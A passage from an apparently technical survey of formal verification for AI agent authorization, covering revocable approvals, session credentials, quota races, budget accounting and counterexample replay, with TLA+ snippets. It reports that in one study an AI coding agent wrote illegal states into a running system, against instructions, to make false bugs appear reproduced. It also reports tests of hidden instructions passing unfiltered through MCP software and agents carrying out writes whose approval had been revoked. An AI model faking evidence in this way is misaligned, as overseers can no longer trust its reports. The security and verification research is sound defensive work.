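| Approval 3 | 7 | Yes |
| Approval 4 | 8 (the current one) | No |

A server might ask whether there is a live approval, and separately whether there is an approval for the current version. Approval 3 satisfies one question and approval 4 the other, so the change goes ahead, although nobody's live approval covers it. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling. In TLA+, with `given[a]` for the version that approval *a* was for, the faulty check and the correct one differ only in where "for some approval" applies:

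```
Pooled == (\E a \in Approvals : live[a]) /\ (\E a \in Approvals : given[a] = version)
Whole  == \E a \in Approvals : live[a] /\ given[a] = version
```

If the model includes only one approval, the two formulas are equivalent, so a checker would pass the faulty server. With two approvals, the checker finds the fault in five steps: approve, edit, approve, revoke, apply. Santos-Grueiro demonstrates pooling only in constructed cases, and none of the 17 advisories involves it.

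### The commit-time rule

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is a rule about the moment when the sink makes an effect permanent. At that moment there must be at least one complete justification for exactly this effect. It consists of:

- a live approval,
- the facts that the approval relied on, such as the ticket's version, all still current,
- any steps that had to come first, all finished,
- a match between the request and the approved target, operation and content,
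- a route to the sink that nobody has canceled.

All of these must belong to the same approval. If one approval lapses but another still fully covers the effect, the effect can go ahead. As with single-use approvals, the sink must check and write in one indivisible step.

This is difficult if one service keeps the approvals and another keeps the tickets, because the ticket service can't lock the approval records while it writes. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service checks the approval and issues a reservation, which permits one exact change to one version of the ticket, can be used only once, and expires after a short time. The ticket service then uses up the reservation in the same step as the write.

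A revocation during the reservation's lifetime comes too late to stop the write. If the lifetime is τ and each clock is within ε of a common time, the write happens at most τ + 2ε after the approval service issues the reservation. (Here ε is an error in seconds, whereas in the lease calculation it was an error in speed.) The worst case occurs when the approval service's clock is ε ahead, so it sets the expiry too late, and the ticket service's clock is ε behind, so it accepts the reservation for too long.

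The window can be short. With sixteen clients writing to different targets across two cloud machines, about 97% of the reserved writes finished within 100 milliseconds, and all finished within 300. When all sixteen clients wrote to the same target, only one in sixteen writes succeeded, even with a ten-second window, because the first write changed the version that the others had reserved.

Santos-Grueiro proved the main properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In any sequence of revocations, edits and writes, each write the sink accepts has a complete justification at that moment, and nobody can use a reservation twice. The proofs assume that every protected effect goes through the sink, that the check and the write form one indivisible step, and that the policy lists all the relevant facts. The guarantee against pooling also requires honest issuers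 and a unique identifier for each justification. Twenty of the 139 theorems are counterexamples that show where a check fails or what happens without one of the conditions. For example, a pooled justification can pass if an issuer reuses an identifier.

The proofs cover a model, not the Python services used in the experiments, and the two differ slightly in how they handle expiry. The model counts time in whole ticks and accepts a reservation at its last tick, while the service refuses one at the exact moment of expiry. This mismatch is harmless because the service is stricter, but the proofs would not have caught a service that was more lenient than the model.

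### Twelve revoked writes

In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, agents fixed bugs in a software library and published the result. After an agent read its approval to publish to production, the owner silently revoked that approval. In 12 such runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the release service checked only whether the target had changed. It applied all 12 revoked production writes, and all the code passed its tests.

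When the release service also checked the approval as part of the write, it applied none of the writes whose approval had been revoked. In a control condition, it applied all 12 authorized writes. In 11 of the 12 runs where the service refused the write, the agent then published to staging, which had its own approval and was the fallback named in the instructions.

The difference between twelve and zero follows from the two services' design, since a service that never checks the approval can't refuse anything. The agents' behavior is more informative. In the protected runs with a silent revocation, no agent checked the approval's status before first trying to publish, though a command for this was available.

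Telling agents about a change helps. In a separate set of tasks, where an owner changed something halfway through, GPT-5.6 Sol ended 25 of 36 runs with an unauthorized effect when it got no notice, and one of 36 when it did. For Sonnet the numbers were 30 and zero. But a revocation can come after the model's last chance to react. With LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, Santos-Grueiro recorded 28 unauthorized writes in which the model had no turn between the change and the write. A more careful model could not have prevented those writes, so the check belongs at the sink.

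### An old approval for new data

The release service in that experiment checked the data and ignored the approval. A runtime can also make the opposite mistake. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, tested DSH, a system that holds agents' actions until someone approves them. If the file starts at revision 5, their run looks like this:

| Step | Latest revision | Contents |
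|---|---|---|
| Session 1 reads the file and queues a write | 5 | original |
| Session 2 gets approval and writes | 6 | session 2's change |
| DSH releases session 1's write | 7 | session 1's change; session 2's is gone |

Before the last step, DSH checked the identity behind the request, the path, the type of operation and the version of the permission. All were valid and nobody had revoked anything, but DSH never compared the file's revision with the one session 1 had read. Only one live run reached this situation, so the result shows that the fault can happen but not how often.

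The repair is to store the revision in the approval and compare it with the current revision when writing. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 300 constructed cases. The original dispatcher overwrote newer data in all 160 cases with a conflict. The repaired dispatcher rejected the write in all 160 and applied it in the other 140, including 100 in which the write had a fresh approval for the new revision. Here too, the comparison and the write must happen in one step.

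A shorter timeout on approvals cannot replace checking that the file is unchanged. Another session can overwrite a file within a second, and someone who takes ten minutes to read a change properly would lose the approval even if the file had stayed the same.

Comparing revisions also causes some refusals that users won't like. Santos-Grueiro's policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so an edit to a field the agent had never read still invalidated the approval. In another case, all five language models in the study put two writes into one message, both with approval for version 7. The first write created version 8, so the sink refused the second. Both refusals are correct under the rule, and an invariant would not flag them. As with the calendar agent, the engineer has to check separately that useful runs are still possible.

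### Credentials that outlive their session

Authority should also end when the work does. *AgentRFC* expresses this for sessions as an invariant, here in slightly simplified notation:

```
session[s] = "closed" => credential[s] = "revoked"
```

MCP doesn't satisfy it, which is why Zheng and colleagues found the attacker-free run in their MCP model. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) says that either side shuts down an MCP session by closing the connection that carries the messages. This doesn't involve the service that issued the token. The standard recommends that servers enforce token expiry and rotation, but *AgentRFC* found no step that revokes tokens when a session closes. Under the earlier classification, this falls short of a recommendation but breaks no written requirement.

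*MCIP* (2025) had already listed the problem among the risks at the end of an MCP session and noted that systems often lack a revocation step. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) lists faults in server code at the same point, including shutting down components in the wrong order and failing to release resources.

All of these studies predate MCP's July 2026 release. Requests in that release are self-contained and don't depend on an open connection, which probably makes the problem more pressing.

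The invariant is too strict for a real design. If one program closes the session and another revokes the credential, there is always a moment between the two, and TLC will report it even for a careful design. One fix is to add a third condition, *closing*, which lasts until the issuer confirms the revocation. Another is to require that no call takes effect under a credential whose session has closed, which is closer to what the shop cares about. *SMCP* (2026), a proposed variant of MCP, supports a rule like this by tying each tool call to a security context that becomes invalid when the session ends, expires or breaks off. The expiry is necessary because an agent that crashes never reports that it has finished.

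An agent can also retain authority it no longer needs within a session. Rashidi's survey covers PORTICO, a system that gives an agent a time-limited token for each subtask and revokes the token as soon as the subtask is complete.

### Showing that the work has stopped

Suppose the shop shuts an agent down completely. It cancels the agent's task and gets an acknowledgment, revokes the agent's token, and sees that the agent's process has exited. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which the agent's work continues even after all these steps. Before the shutdown, the agent had put a message in a durable queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. A worker on another machine later takes the message from the queue and completes the reservation.

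| Observation | What it shows | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The endpoint acknowledges the cancellation | It received the request and may have acted on it | A step already under way finishes |
| The issuer has revoked the token | Servers that consult the issuer will refuse this token | A job that no longer needs the token goes ahead, or another agent uses a token derived from it |
| The process has exited | One program on one machine has stopped | Queues, timers and remote tasks carry on without it |

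Combining these observations is no better than using the best one alone, because none of them covers a message that another service has already accepted. Both MCP and A2A treat cancellation as a request that the other side tries to honor, so the acknowledgment guarantees no more than what is listed in the table.

Stopping everything the agent ever touched would go too far, because the worker may also be doing jobs for the finance department under that department's own authority. Zhu and Wang let such work continue if the other authority is sufficient by itself, and require the system to record the switch. Without that record, the old agent's job could continue under the finance department's name.

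The procedure starts with a *cut*, in which the issuer retires the old authority and stops granting anything new under it. A cut doesn't stop a job that was already ready to run, because that job needs nothing more from the issuer. So each sink also installs a fence and refuses any further attempt under the old authority. Each effect that got through before the fence needs a receipt.

Finally, the system accounts for every message between services. Two services can both be idle while a message is in transit between them. A model of a shutdown therefore needs a variable for messages in transit as well as one for each service's queue. If the engineer leaves out the variable for messages in transit, the checker will pass a design that declares the work finished as soon as all the queues are empty.

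The procedure has three possible results. The authority is *quiescent* if nothing can take effect under it anymore, and *not quiescent* if there is evidence of live work. If evidence is missing, the result is *indeterminate*, and waiting for an answer, however long, does not make it a success.

Zhu and Wang tested a program that carries this out. The same piece of work was always ready to run before the shutdown began:

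| What the shutdown included | Runs | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | accepted in both |
| Cut without a fence | 1 | accepted |
| Cut and fence | 2 | refused in both |
| Cut and fence, then a restart | 1 | refused |
| Cut and fence, then an attempt by a process with old data | 1 | refused |

These are seven of 17 test cases, all of which came out as expected. A separately written checker gave the same results and rejected all 44 deliberately falsified records. Since the timing was the same with and without the fence, the comparison is good evidence that the fence stops the late effect. But everything ran locally, the "effects" were entries in a record, and no outside provider took part, so the tests don't show how a real payment service would behave.

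The guarantee depends on nine assumptions, and the claim that the procedure eventually finishes needs two more. The hardest to meet is probably having a complete list of every service, queue and sink the old authority can reach. Each sink must also be able to install a fence that survives a crash, and each message between services needs a unique identifier and a recorded outcome. If an outside service offers no fence, enforced expiry, final receipt or reliable way to query its state, the result is indeterminate.

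MCP and A2A cancellations don't supply this evidence by themselves, so a company that shut down an agent with ordinary integrations today would most likely get an "indeterminate" result. It could improve that result by putting fences at the sinks it runs itself and by choosing providers that enforce an expiry on pending requests, since Zhu and Wang accept an enforced expiry as proof that a message can no longer have an effect. Even a full certificate covers only future effects, so it doesn't reverse refunds issued before the fence.

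## Quotas and shared limits

A quota ends an agent's authority at a set count rather than a set time, so some program has to keep track of the count. The simplest error is for a server to read the count in one step and change it in another.

### Two requests for the last place

In this model, `M` is the cap, `used` is the count, and each request first passes a check and later adds itself to the count:

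```
Check(i) == step[i] = "new" /\ used < M
            /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![i] = "passed"] /\ UNCHANGED used

Write(i) == step[i] = "passed" /\ used' = used + 1
            /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![i] = "written"]
```

OpenClaw, the agent product with 13 of the 17 advisories described earlier, has a cap of this kind. People reach an OpenClaw agent through chat apps, and a stranger who writes to it has to wait for the owner's approval. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, at most three such requests can be pending for each chat account, and the agent ignores further ones until the owner approves one or one expires after an hour. Suppose two are pending and two more strangers write at the same moment:

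| Step | Pending | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | new | new |
| Check A | 2 | passed | new |
| Check B | 2 | passed | passed |
| Write A | 3 | written | passed |
| Write B | 4 | written | written |

If M − 1 units of an M-unit quota are in use and *n* requests arrive together, all of them can pass the check before any of them writes, which brings the count to M − 1 + *n*. It can't go higher, because at most M − 1 units are in use when the last request passes its check, and at most *n* requests are then waiting to write. The count can exceed the quota by *n* − 1, whatever the quota is, so a race that barely matters for a limit of 10,000 calls can double a limit of one payment.

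The fix is to check and write in one indivisible step. OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* lists a TLA+ model of each design. The model checker TLC finds a violation when the check and the write are separate, but not when they are a single step. Three more pairs of models cover repeated or refreshed requests from the same stranger, which should not take up a second place. The models' repository is no longer public, so outsiders can't rerun these checks. Before version 2026.4.4, OpenClaw also had a real race in a different counter, which could let simultaneous login attempts get past a rate limit, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-41913* (2026).

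Some servers store the number they read plus one instead of adding one to the current count. In the example above, both requests read 2 and both store 3, so the invariant `used <= M` holds in every state even though four requests are pending. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem when two servers lose contact and each spends the last unit. After they reconnect, both records show zero units remaining, which looks correct. The invariant therefore has to count the actual requests or payments, not the server's record of them.

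### Reserve, settle, release

A pending request always takes up one place, but with a budget in tokens or dollars, the host doesn't know how much a call will use until it is over. The usual solution is to reserve an upper estimate before the call and correct it afterward. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, distinguishes this reservation from a preflight check, which rejects a call that can't fit but holds no quota for one that can. Two calls can therefore both pass a preflight check based on the same remaining units.

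The protocol has three actions. *Reserve* moves an estimate *r* from the available units to the reserved ones, if that many are available. *Settle* records the actual cost *c* when the receipt arrives and returns the rest. *Release* returns the whole reservation if the call certainly never took effect. The accounting law is

available + reserved + spent = quota.

It holds at the start, when everything is available, and each action changes the three numbers by amounts that cancel out:

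| Action | Available | Reserved | Spent | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | −r | +r | 0 | 0 |
| Settle | +(r − c) | −r | +c | 0 |
| Release | +r | −r | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the total budget constant doesn't by itself limit spending, because one agent's balance can be negative. *Concordat* (2026), which describes a library for agents that hand work to each other, reports that version 0.0.3 of the library accepted negative amounts when one agent gave part of its budget to another. An agent with 100 units could give −20 to an agent with none, leaving balances of 120 and −20, which still total 100. The next version rejects negative amounts.

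The three numbers are also only the host's records. To find out whether they match reality, the model needs a fourth variable, `charged`, for what the provider has actually charged, and a second invariant:

charged ≤ spent + reserved.

If this and the law both hold and `available` is never negative, the provider can't have charged more than the quota. Three ordinary problems show why the engineer should check both invariants. In each case the quota is 100 and the estimate for a call is 30:

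| What happens | Available | Reserved | Spent | Sum | Charged | Charged after using the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A call costs 20, as planned | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| The host retries under the same reservation, and both attempts cost 20 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 40 | 120 |
| The host settles one call's receipt for 20 twice while a second call, which costs 30, is still out | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 50 | 110 |
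| A call costs 50, and the host doesn't take the extra 20 from the available units | 70 | 0 | 50 | 120 | 50 | 120 |

Only the last of these violates the law. In the third case, the second receipt releases a different call's reservation, so the sum stays at 100 and nothing goes negative.

The host can fix the retry by making a new reservation for every attempt. It can also attach a key that lets the provider recognize the second attempt as a repeat and charge only once. Zhu and Wang point out that such a key doesn't replace the reservation, because two calls with different keys can still use the same units. Duplicate receipts are harmless if the host records which calls it has settled.

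The overrun is harder to handle, because deducting the extra 20 afterward restores the sum but may make the available balance negative. The estimate therefore has to be a true maximum. If a provider may exceed a stated limit by some tolerance, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) requires the reservation to include that tolerance. It also requires the host to reserve before it sends an instruction, because a host that records spending only when receipts arrive has nothing set aside for instructions already sent.

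A host may also never learn whether a call took effect. Releasing the reservation after a timeout leads to the same double payment as in the late-call model. *Agent libOS* instead charges the full estimate when the outcome is unclear and it has no better measurement. Zhu and Wang keep the units in a separate *quarantined* category until the sink proves what happened, or write them off permanently. Their law has six parts instead of three, with available, in-transit, reserved, quarantined, committed and forfeited units adding up to the number issued. The write-offs waste some quota, but the amount is recorded.

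### Splitting a budget and copying it

Suppose the shop's agent has 100 units and gives work to the returns agent and the courier's agent:

| Design | Shop's agent | Returns agent | Courier's agent | Total they can spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Copied | 0 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Split, but the shop's agent keeps its own | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 |

The `NoWidening` rule for permissions would accept all three designs, because no agent receives more than the shop's agent had. Two agents can both hold permission to read orders without harm, but they can't both spend the same dollar. A correct delegation action has to take units away from the giver:

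```
Give(a, b, x) == a # b /\ x > 0 /\ x <= free[a]
                 /\ free' = [free EXCEPT ![a] = free[a] - x,

![b] = free[b] + x]
```

The condition `x > 0` rules out the fault in *Concordat*. The condition `a # b` stops an agent from giving units to itself. Without it, the agent would gain *x* units, because TLA+ would apply the second change after the first, using the old value of `free`.

The invariant has to add up the available, reserved and spent units of every agent, including agents that have finished. If the agents run on separate machines, it also has to count units in transit. Otherwise the sum drops as soon as units leave the shop's agent, and TLC reports a violation in a correct design. An engineer might then stop the false alarm by weakening the invariant from "equals 100" to "at most 100", but it would no longer detect real losses of units. Both versions detect the error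 if a message carrying 40 units arrives twice, because the sum reaches 140.

Copying can be safe if each amount is a ceiling on spending rather than a balance the agent owns. In *Agent libOS*, each charge counts against the agent that makes it and against every agent above it. The returns agent and the courier's agent can then each have a ceiling of 60, because the ceiling of 100 on the shop's agent still applies to their combined spending. This wastes less quota than a fixed split, in which one agent may run out while another has units left over. But every call has to reserve units from a shared counter, so the agents must be able to reach it, and the race described above can occur again.

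Zhu and Wang prove that this tradeoff is unavoidable. If two groups of agents lose contact and one unit of quota belongs to neither, neither group can tell whether the other has spent it. At least one group must therefore refuse to spend it, or both may spend it. To keep working while disconnected, each group needs units that it alone owns.

### A cap over the wrong set

OpenClaw's cap on pending requests had a second fault, unrelated to the race. OSV's *CVE-2026-41346* (2026) explains that, before version 2026.3.31, the program counted pending requests per channel, such as Telegram, instead of per account. An attacker could fill the three places through one account and block new requests on another. The maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-WWFP-W96M-C6X8* (2026), describes this as an availability problem that gave nobody access to data or another account's approvals.

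The correctly scoped invariant, "at most three pending requests per account", would not have caught the fault. The faulty program caps the whole channel at three, so no account on it can exceed three either. The engineer also has to add a rule that the program refuses a request only when that request's own account already has three pending. OpenClaw's description of its formal models states the cap "for a channel", so a model that followed that wording would have the same wrong scope as the code.

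The opposite mistake, counting separately when the limit should be shared, lets agents exceed the quota. An invariant on the total does catch that.

### Shares and actual use

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a contract for each agent that includes limits on tokens, calls, time and money. It opens with the case of two agents that fell into a loop of clarifying questions and ran up a $47,000 bill over eleven days. When one agent delegates to others, their combined budgets may not exceed its own, and whatever they don't use returns to a common pool.

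Ye and Tan tested this on 50 research topics, with three agents working in sequence and 100,000 tokens to divide among them, and report zero violations of the conservation rule. But in one of these runs, an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The zero therefore refers to the shares, which a program adds up before any work starts, and is little evidence of how many tokens agents actually use. Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10 to 15% of the budget, which here would be at most 15,000 tokens, less than the 16,000 overrun.

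This happens because the monitor can count a call's tokens only after the call returns, so it can stop the next call but not the current one. If several agents are working at once, each can exceed its share by up to one call's tokens. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) instead checks the shares for a planned tree of agents before the first call. This finds a bad division of the budget sooner, but the paper's guarantee still assumes that something keeps each agent within its share.

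### Sixty-three overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects reports of agents that spent more than intended. Khan selected 21 agent projects on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars and either offered a budget setting or had a report of excessive spending. Khan then searched their issue trackers for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", found 167 candidates, and kept the 110 that described a loss, a specific cause or a maintainer's acknowledgment of the problem. Of these, 63 are confirmed incidents, 28 are gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 are requests for a budget feature and 5 are borderline.

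A second person labelled the reports without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The labels were "fixed bug", "unfixed bug", "maintainer's comment" and "feature request". The figure of 63 comes from a separate grouping, which Khan says can't be recomputed from those labels alone, so the kappa supports that figure only indirectly.

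Khan also sorted the reports by cause. The largest groups are retry loops, with 27 reports, and costs that users couldn't see, with 22. Eleven reports involve several agents spending at once. Agreement on the causes was much lower, with a kappa of 0.44, so these counts are rough.

Khan looked for projects with spending problems, so the catalog shows that such overruns recur but not how common they are. In a second sample of 20 projects, chosen by popularity, 12 had similar reports, though only one person classified them. Most losses of known size are small compared with Ye and Tan's case. One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days, and the largest loss was about $2,150.

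### Three calls at once

To study the delegation fault, Khan had three agents call Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time on a shared budget. The unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units in most versions, and the estimate was 31:

| Version | Budget | Calls let through | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, reservation under a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
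| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, reservation under a lock | 60 | 1 | 1 (shorter prompt) | 0 of 30 |

In the first version, the counter race, each agent checks the budget, waits for the language model and only then records the cost, so all three agents pass the check while the recorded spending is still zero. Khan set the language model's randomness to zero, which makes the 30 runs nearly identical, so they show that the fault can occur but not how often it would occur in practice.

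The more cautious designs in the other rows allowed fewer calls than the budget could cover. Two calls would have fit into 60 units, but the locked versions allowed only one because two reservations come to 62. After the first call settled, 37 units were available, so an agent that waited could have made the second call. Splitting the budget three ways satisfied every spending rule, but no agent could make a call because each had 20 units and needed 31.

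In the split versions, the Rust compiler rules out the race before the program runs. Each budget is a value with a single owner. Spending from it or splitting it uses up the old value and produces new ones, and the compiler rejects any code that still refers to the old one. Khan translated the faulty pattern into Rust in three ways, with agents sharing a budget, copying it, or using it after a split, and none of the translations compiled. Programmers call a type with this restriction *affine*, meaning that a program can use each value at most once. Dropping a value unused loses some budget but can't cause an overrun.

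This protection covers mistakes in a single program. It doesn't extend to agents on different machines, and any code with access to the function that creates budgets can create more. It also doesn't make the cap stricter. In Khan's tests with a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same estimates never went over budget either. In a comparison where some calls fit the budget and others didn't, the Rust library, a locked Python counter and Agent Contracts all stayed within it, but with the library's types a programmer can't forget the lock.

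### Estimates and bills

Khan's dollar limit depends on four assumptions about billing. The estimate of input tokens must be at least the number the provider bills for. The provider must not bill for more output than the limit in the request, and prices must stay the same during the session. When a call settles, the host must record a cost at least as high as what the provider charges.

The assumption about output doesn't hold for reasoning models, because providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the output limit doesn't cover. There are often 5 to 50 times as many hidden tokens as visible ones. For these models, Khan recommends using the provider's own limit on reasoning as the main control.

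The assumption about reported costs also fails in practice, and Khan cites four reports of missing or wrong usage figures. To see what this does to the cap, Khan simulated 1,000 sessions with a provider that reports only part of each cost:

| Share of the cost reported | Sessions over budget | Average excess, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0% |
| Half | 666 | 14% |
| A fifth | 1,000 | 138% |

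The host can't detect this from its own records, since the accounting law holds throughout. In another simulation with costs reported at one-fifth of their actual value, the host compared its records with the real bill after every three calls. This cut the number of sessions over budget to 593 and the average excess to 23%. The host can also avoid relying on reported costs by never returning the unused part of a reservation. But Khan's default method reserves about 2.5 times the actual cost in the median case and 6.2 times on average, so most of the budget would go unused.

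Khan used several tools to check the library's specification, a ledger with six variables. TLC searched its states, TLAPS checked a proof of it, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, checked a version closer to the source code. Loom, which explores the possible orders of steps in a concurrent Rust program, tested small cases. Khan presents these results as evidence that the specification is consistent, not as a proof about the compiled program.

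The written proof of the spending limit also has a gap. It relies on the claim that all reservations together can't exceed the budget, which is false once the host returns unused units. With a budget of 100, a call can reserve 60 units and use 10, and the host then returns the other 50. If a second call does the same, the reservations add up to 120, although the agent has used only 20. The proof works if it counts only the part of each reservation that wasn't returned, as in the accounting law.

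## Validating a counterexample and repairing the design

A counterexample is a run of the model, and the real system may not be able to follow it. For example, if the payment service has the ten-second limit described earlier and the host waits thirty seconds, the double refund in the late-call design can't happen, and the shop has nothing to fix.

Such false alarms are common. *Specula* (Cheng, Su et al., 2026) describes a system in which AI coding agents write TLA+ models of existing software, check them with TLC and try to reproduce each violation in the real code. Of the violations that reached the reproduction stage, 47.5% were real bugs. The agents dismissed another 48.8% based on evidence from the software, then used that evidence to correct the model or its invariants.

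### Finding the source of a violation

The engineer can check each step of the trace for the rule or code that allows it. Zheng and colleagues sort the results into five classes. They first compare the trace with the text of the standard, then test real software to decide whether the implementation is also at fault.

| Class | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The written rules allow the unsafe run | MCP's session rules leave a gap, but the layer that carries the messages closes it |
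| Implementation | The rules forbid the behavior, but the software does it anyway | MCP servers must sanitize tool output, but the standard's own software kit passes it on unchanged |
| Both | The rules allow the run and the software follows it | An A2A agent passes on more authority than it received |
| Model error | The model allows a step that the system rules out | A refund arrives after thirty seconds at a service that refuses it after ten |
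| Ambiguous text | The rules have more than one reading | An approval lasts an hour, but the rules don't define when the hour starts |

The examples of a model error and of ambiguous text come from the shop. The MCP example of unsanitized output fits the definition of an implementation failure because the standard forbids it, but Zheng and colleagues list it under "both" in their results, apparently because the model and the software each reached the bad state.

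The requirement can also be wrong, and none of the five classes covers that. When a check fails, Specula's agents consider whether the error is in the invariant, the model or the code. For SONiC, an operating system for network switches, an agent wrote the invariant that a link's two gateways are never both on standby. TLC found a violation, but it was a normal handover from one gateway to the other. The agent revised the invariant, and TLC found another legitimate case that violated it. The invariant took four revisions to get right.

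According to Cheng, Su and colleagues, the agents usually recognize a wrong invariant but have trouble distinguishing a wrong model from a real bug. The code doesn't directly show whether the program can reach the bad state in the counterexample. Specula relies on later tests to catch these mistakes. If an agent takes a modelling error for a bug, the supposed bug won't reproduce. If it takes a bug for a modelling error, it changes the model to exclude the bad state, and the model then rejects logs in which the real program reached that state. This second check is weaker for rare races, because the logs may not contain one.

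### Abstraction refinement

If the engineer has both a detailed and a simplified model, a program can automatically look for impossible steps in a counterexample. In this method, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a checker searches the simplified model, and the program tests each counterexample against the detailed one. *Detecting Spurious Counterexamples Efficiently in Abstract Model Checking* (2011) describes a version that simplifies a model by hiding some of its variables.

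In the repaired refund design, the payment service refuses expired calls. If we simplify the model by hiding `free`, the number of free units, each state consists only of the conditions of the two calls, and the host can send a call if any value of `free` would allow it. All 16 combinations of conditions are now reachable, and the checker returns a double refund in four steps: Request 1, Request 2, Land 1, Land 2.

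To test this run, the program follows it through the detailed model and keeps track of which detailed states fit:

| Step | Call 1 | Call 2 | Values of `free` that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | new | new | 1 |
| Request 1 | pending | new | 0 |
| Request 2 | pending | pending | none |

The counterexample is spurious because no detailed state matches it after the second request. This happens because the simplified state with call 1 *pending* and call 2 *new* merges two detailed states. The design can reach the one with `free = 0` but can't send call 2 from it. The other, with `free = 1`, would allow call 2, but the design never reaches it. The refinement separates the two states, here by making `free` visible again. The checker then finds 12 reachable states and no violation.

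A solver can help find the separation. The statement `free = 0` follows from the steps up to Request 1 and contradicts the condition for Request 2. Logicians call such a statement a Craig interpolant. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) explains how checkers use interpolants to start from a very coarse model and add detail only where it is needed to remove a false alarm. Removing one false alarm can leave others of a different length, so the loop may need several rounds. Finding the coarsest separation that works is NP-hard when states are the contents of a program's memory, according to *Correctness Kernels of Abstract Interpretations* (2009), so tools use heuristics.

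A pass on the simplified model is reliable because hiding a variable in this way can add runs but never removes any. However, the loop only compares one model with another, so if the detailed model also lacks the payment service's ten-second rule, the late refund will look like a genuine counterexample.

### Replaying the steps in real software

Replay tests a counterexample against the software itself. For the double refund, an engineer could connect the host to a test copy of the payment service through a proxy that can hold messages back. A script makes the agent's calls, so the test needs no language model:

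| Model action | What the test does | Refunds in the payment service's records |
|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | Sends the first call, which the proxy holds | 0 |
| Timeout 1 | Moves the host's clock past the time limit | 0 |
| Request 2 | Sends the second call, which the proxy also holds | 0 |
| Land 1 | Releases the first call | 1 |
| Land 2 | Releases the second call | 2 |

The test should check the invariant after every step, because some violations, such as a refund paid before its approval, are no longer visible at the end. The test should also count refunds at the payment service, because the host's records show nothing wrong.

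AgentThread, the system built by Zheng and colleagues, automates most of this. The researchers wrote an adapter by hand for each piece of software, which maps the names of the model's actions to real calls. A shared program then follows TLC's trace, runs each action through the adapter and evaluates the invariant after each step. They report 80 tests:

| Target | Tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MCP software kit | 18 | 5 findings confirmed |
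| Agent Client Protocol kit | 16 | 6 confirmed |
| A2A kit | 13 | 4 confirmed |
| Agent Communication Protocol kit | 9 | 3 confirmed |
| Agent Network Protocol kit | 8 | 2 confirmed |
| Combined protocols | 9 | Includes one hidden instruction that got across in a live run |
| Three MCP reference servers | 7 | All 11 patterns of hidden instructions got through unfiltered |

Some of these tests run the software until it reaches a state that breaks the invariant. Others inspect source code or data types to show that a control is absent, for example that the kit has no function or field that could enforce a rule. An absent control is weaker evidence about a deployed system, because the company that built it may have added the control. Four of the nine tests of combined protocols are inspections. For the software kits, Zheng and colleagues report only that each group includes tests of running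 software, so it isn't clear how many of those 80 tests are inspections.

Even tests of running software support only narrow conclusions. Five texts with hidden instructions passed through the MCP kit unmodified. This shows that the kit doesn't sanitize tool output, but not how often a language model would follow those instructions.

The researchers tested ten findings by running MCP and A2A software, and reproduced nine. The exception was from an MCP check on sessions and safe defaults. TLC had found a violation because MCP's session rules leave a gap and the model omitted the HTTP layer, which compensated for the gap in the running software. An MCP server on the same machine as the agent can communicate without HTTP, so the gap may still matter there.

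The number of confirmed findings is uncertain. The paper's overview lists 12 of the 35 single-protocol findings as confirmed, but the outcomes in the table above add up to 20. The counts match for MCP, A2A and the Agent Communication Protocol. For the Agent Client Protocol, the overview lists no confirmed findings, but the test results show six.

Races inside a program are harder to replay because the test has to control the timing. Specula's agents first try ordinary calls from outside, then pauses between the calls, then a special starting condition such as a value left behind by a crash, and finally pauses inside the program's own code. This method reproduced a deadlock that had been in libgomp, the part of the GCC compiler that runs programs in parallel, for at least five years. The deadlock occurs when an outside thread finishes a task only after every other thread has started waiting,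 and a well-placed pause in that thread triggers it every time.

A failed replay doesn't prove that a counterexample is false, since the right timing may just be hard to produce. A successful replay isn't proof of a real bug either, because the test itself can put the system into an illegal state. When Specula ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached the reproduction stage. The agent correctly classified 33 of them as false, but for the other six it wrote illegal states directly into the running system, against its instructions. In the shop example, a test would be doing the same if it added a second payment to the database and then reported a double refund. Cheng, Su and colleagues saw no such cases with the stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

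### Checking logs against the model

Trace validation can reveal a step that the model lacks, which replay can't do because the checker never returns a run containing that step. The engineer adds logging to the real software, records some runs, and uses TLC to check whether the model allows the same steps. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024) describes tools that do this for Java programs. The log doesn't have to include every variable, because TLC can work out some of the missing values.

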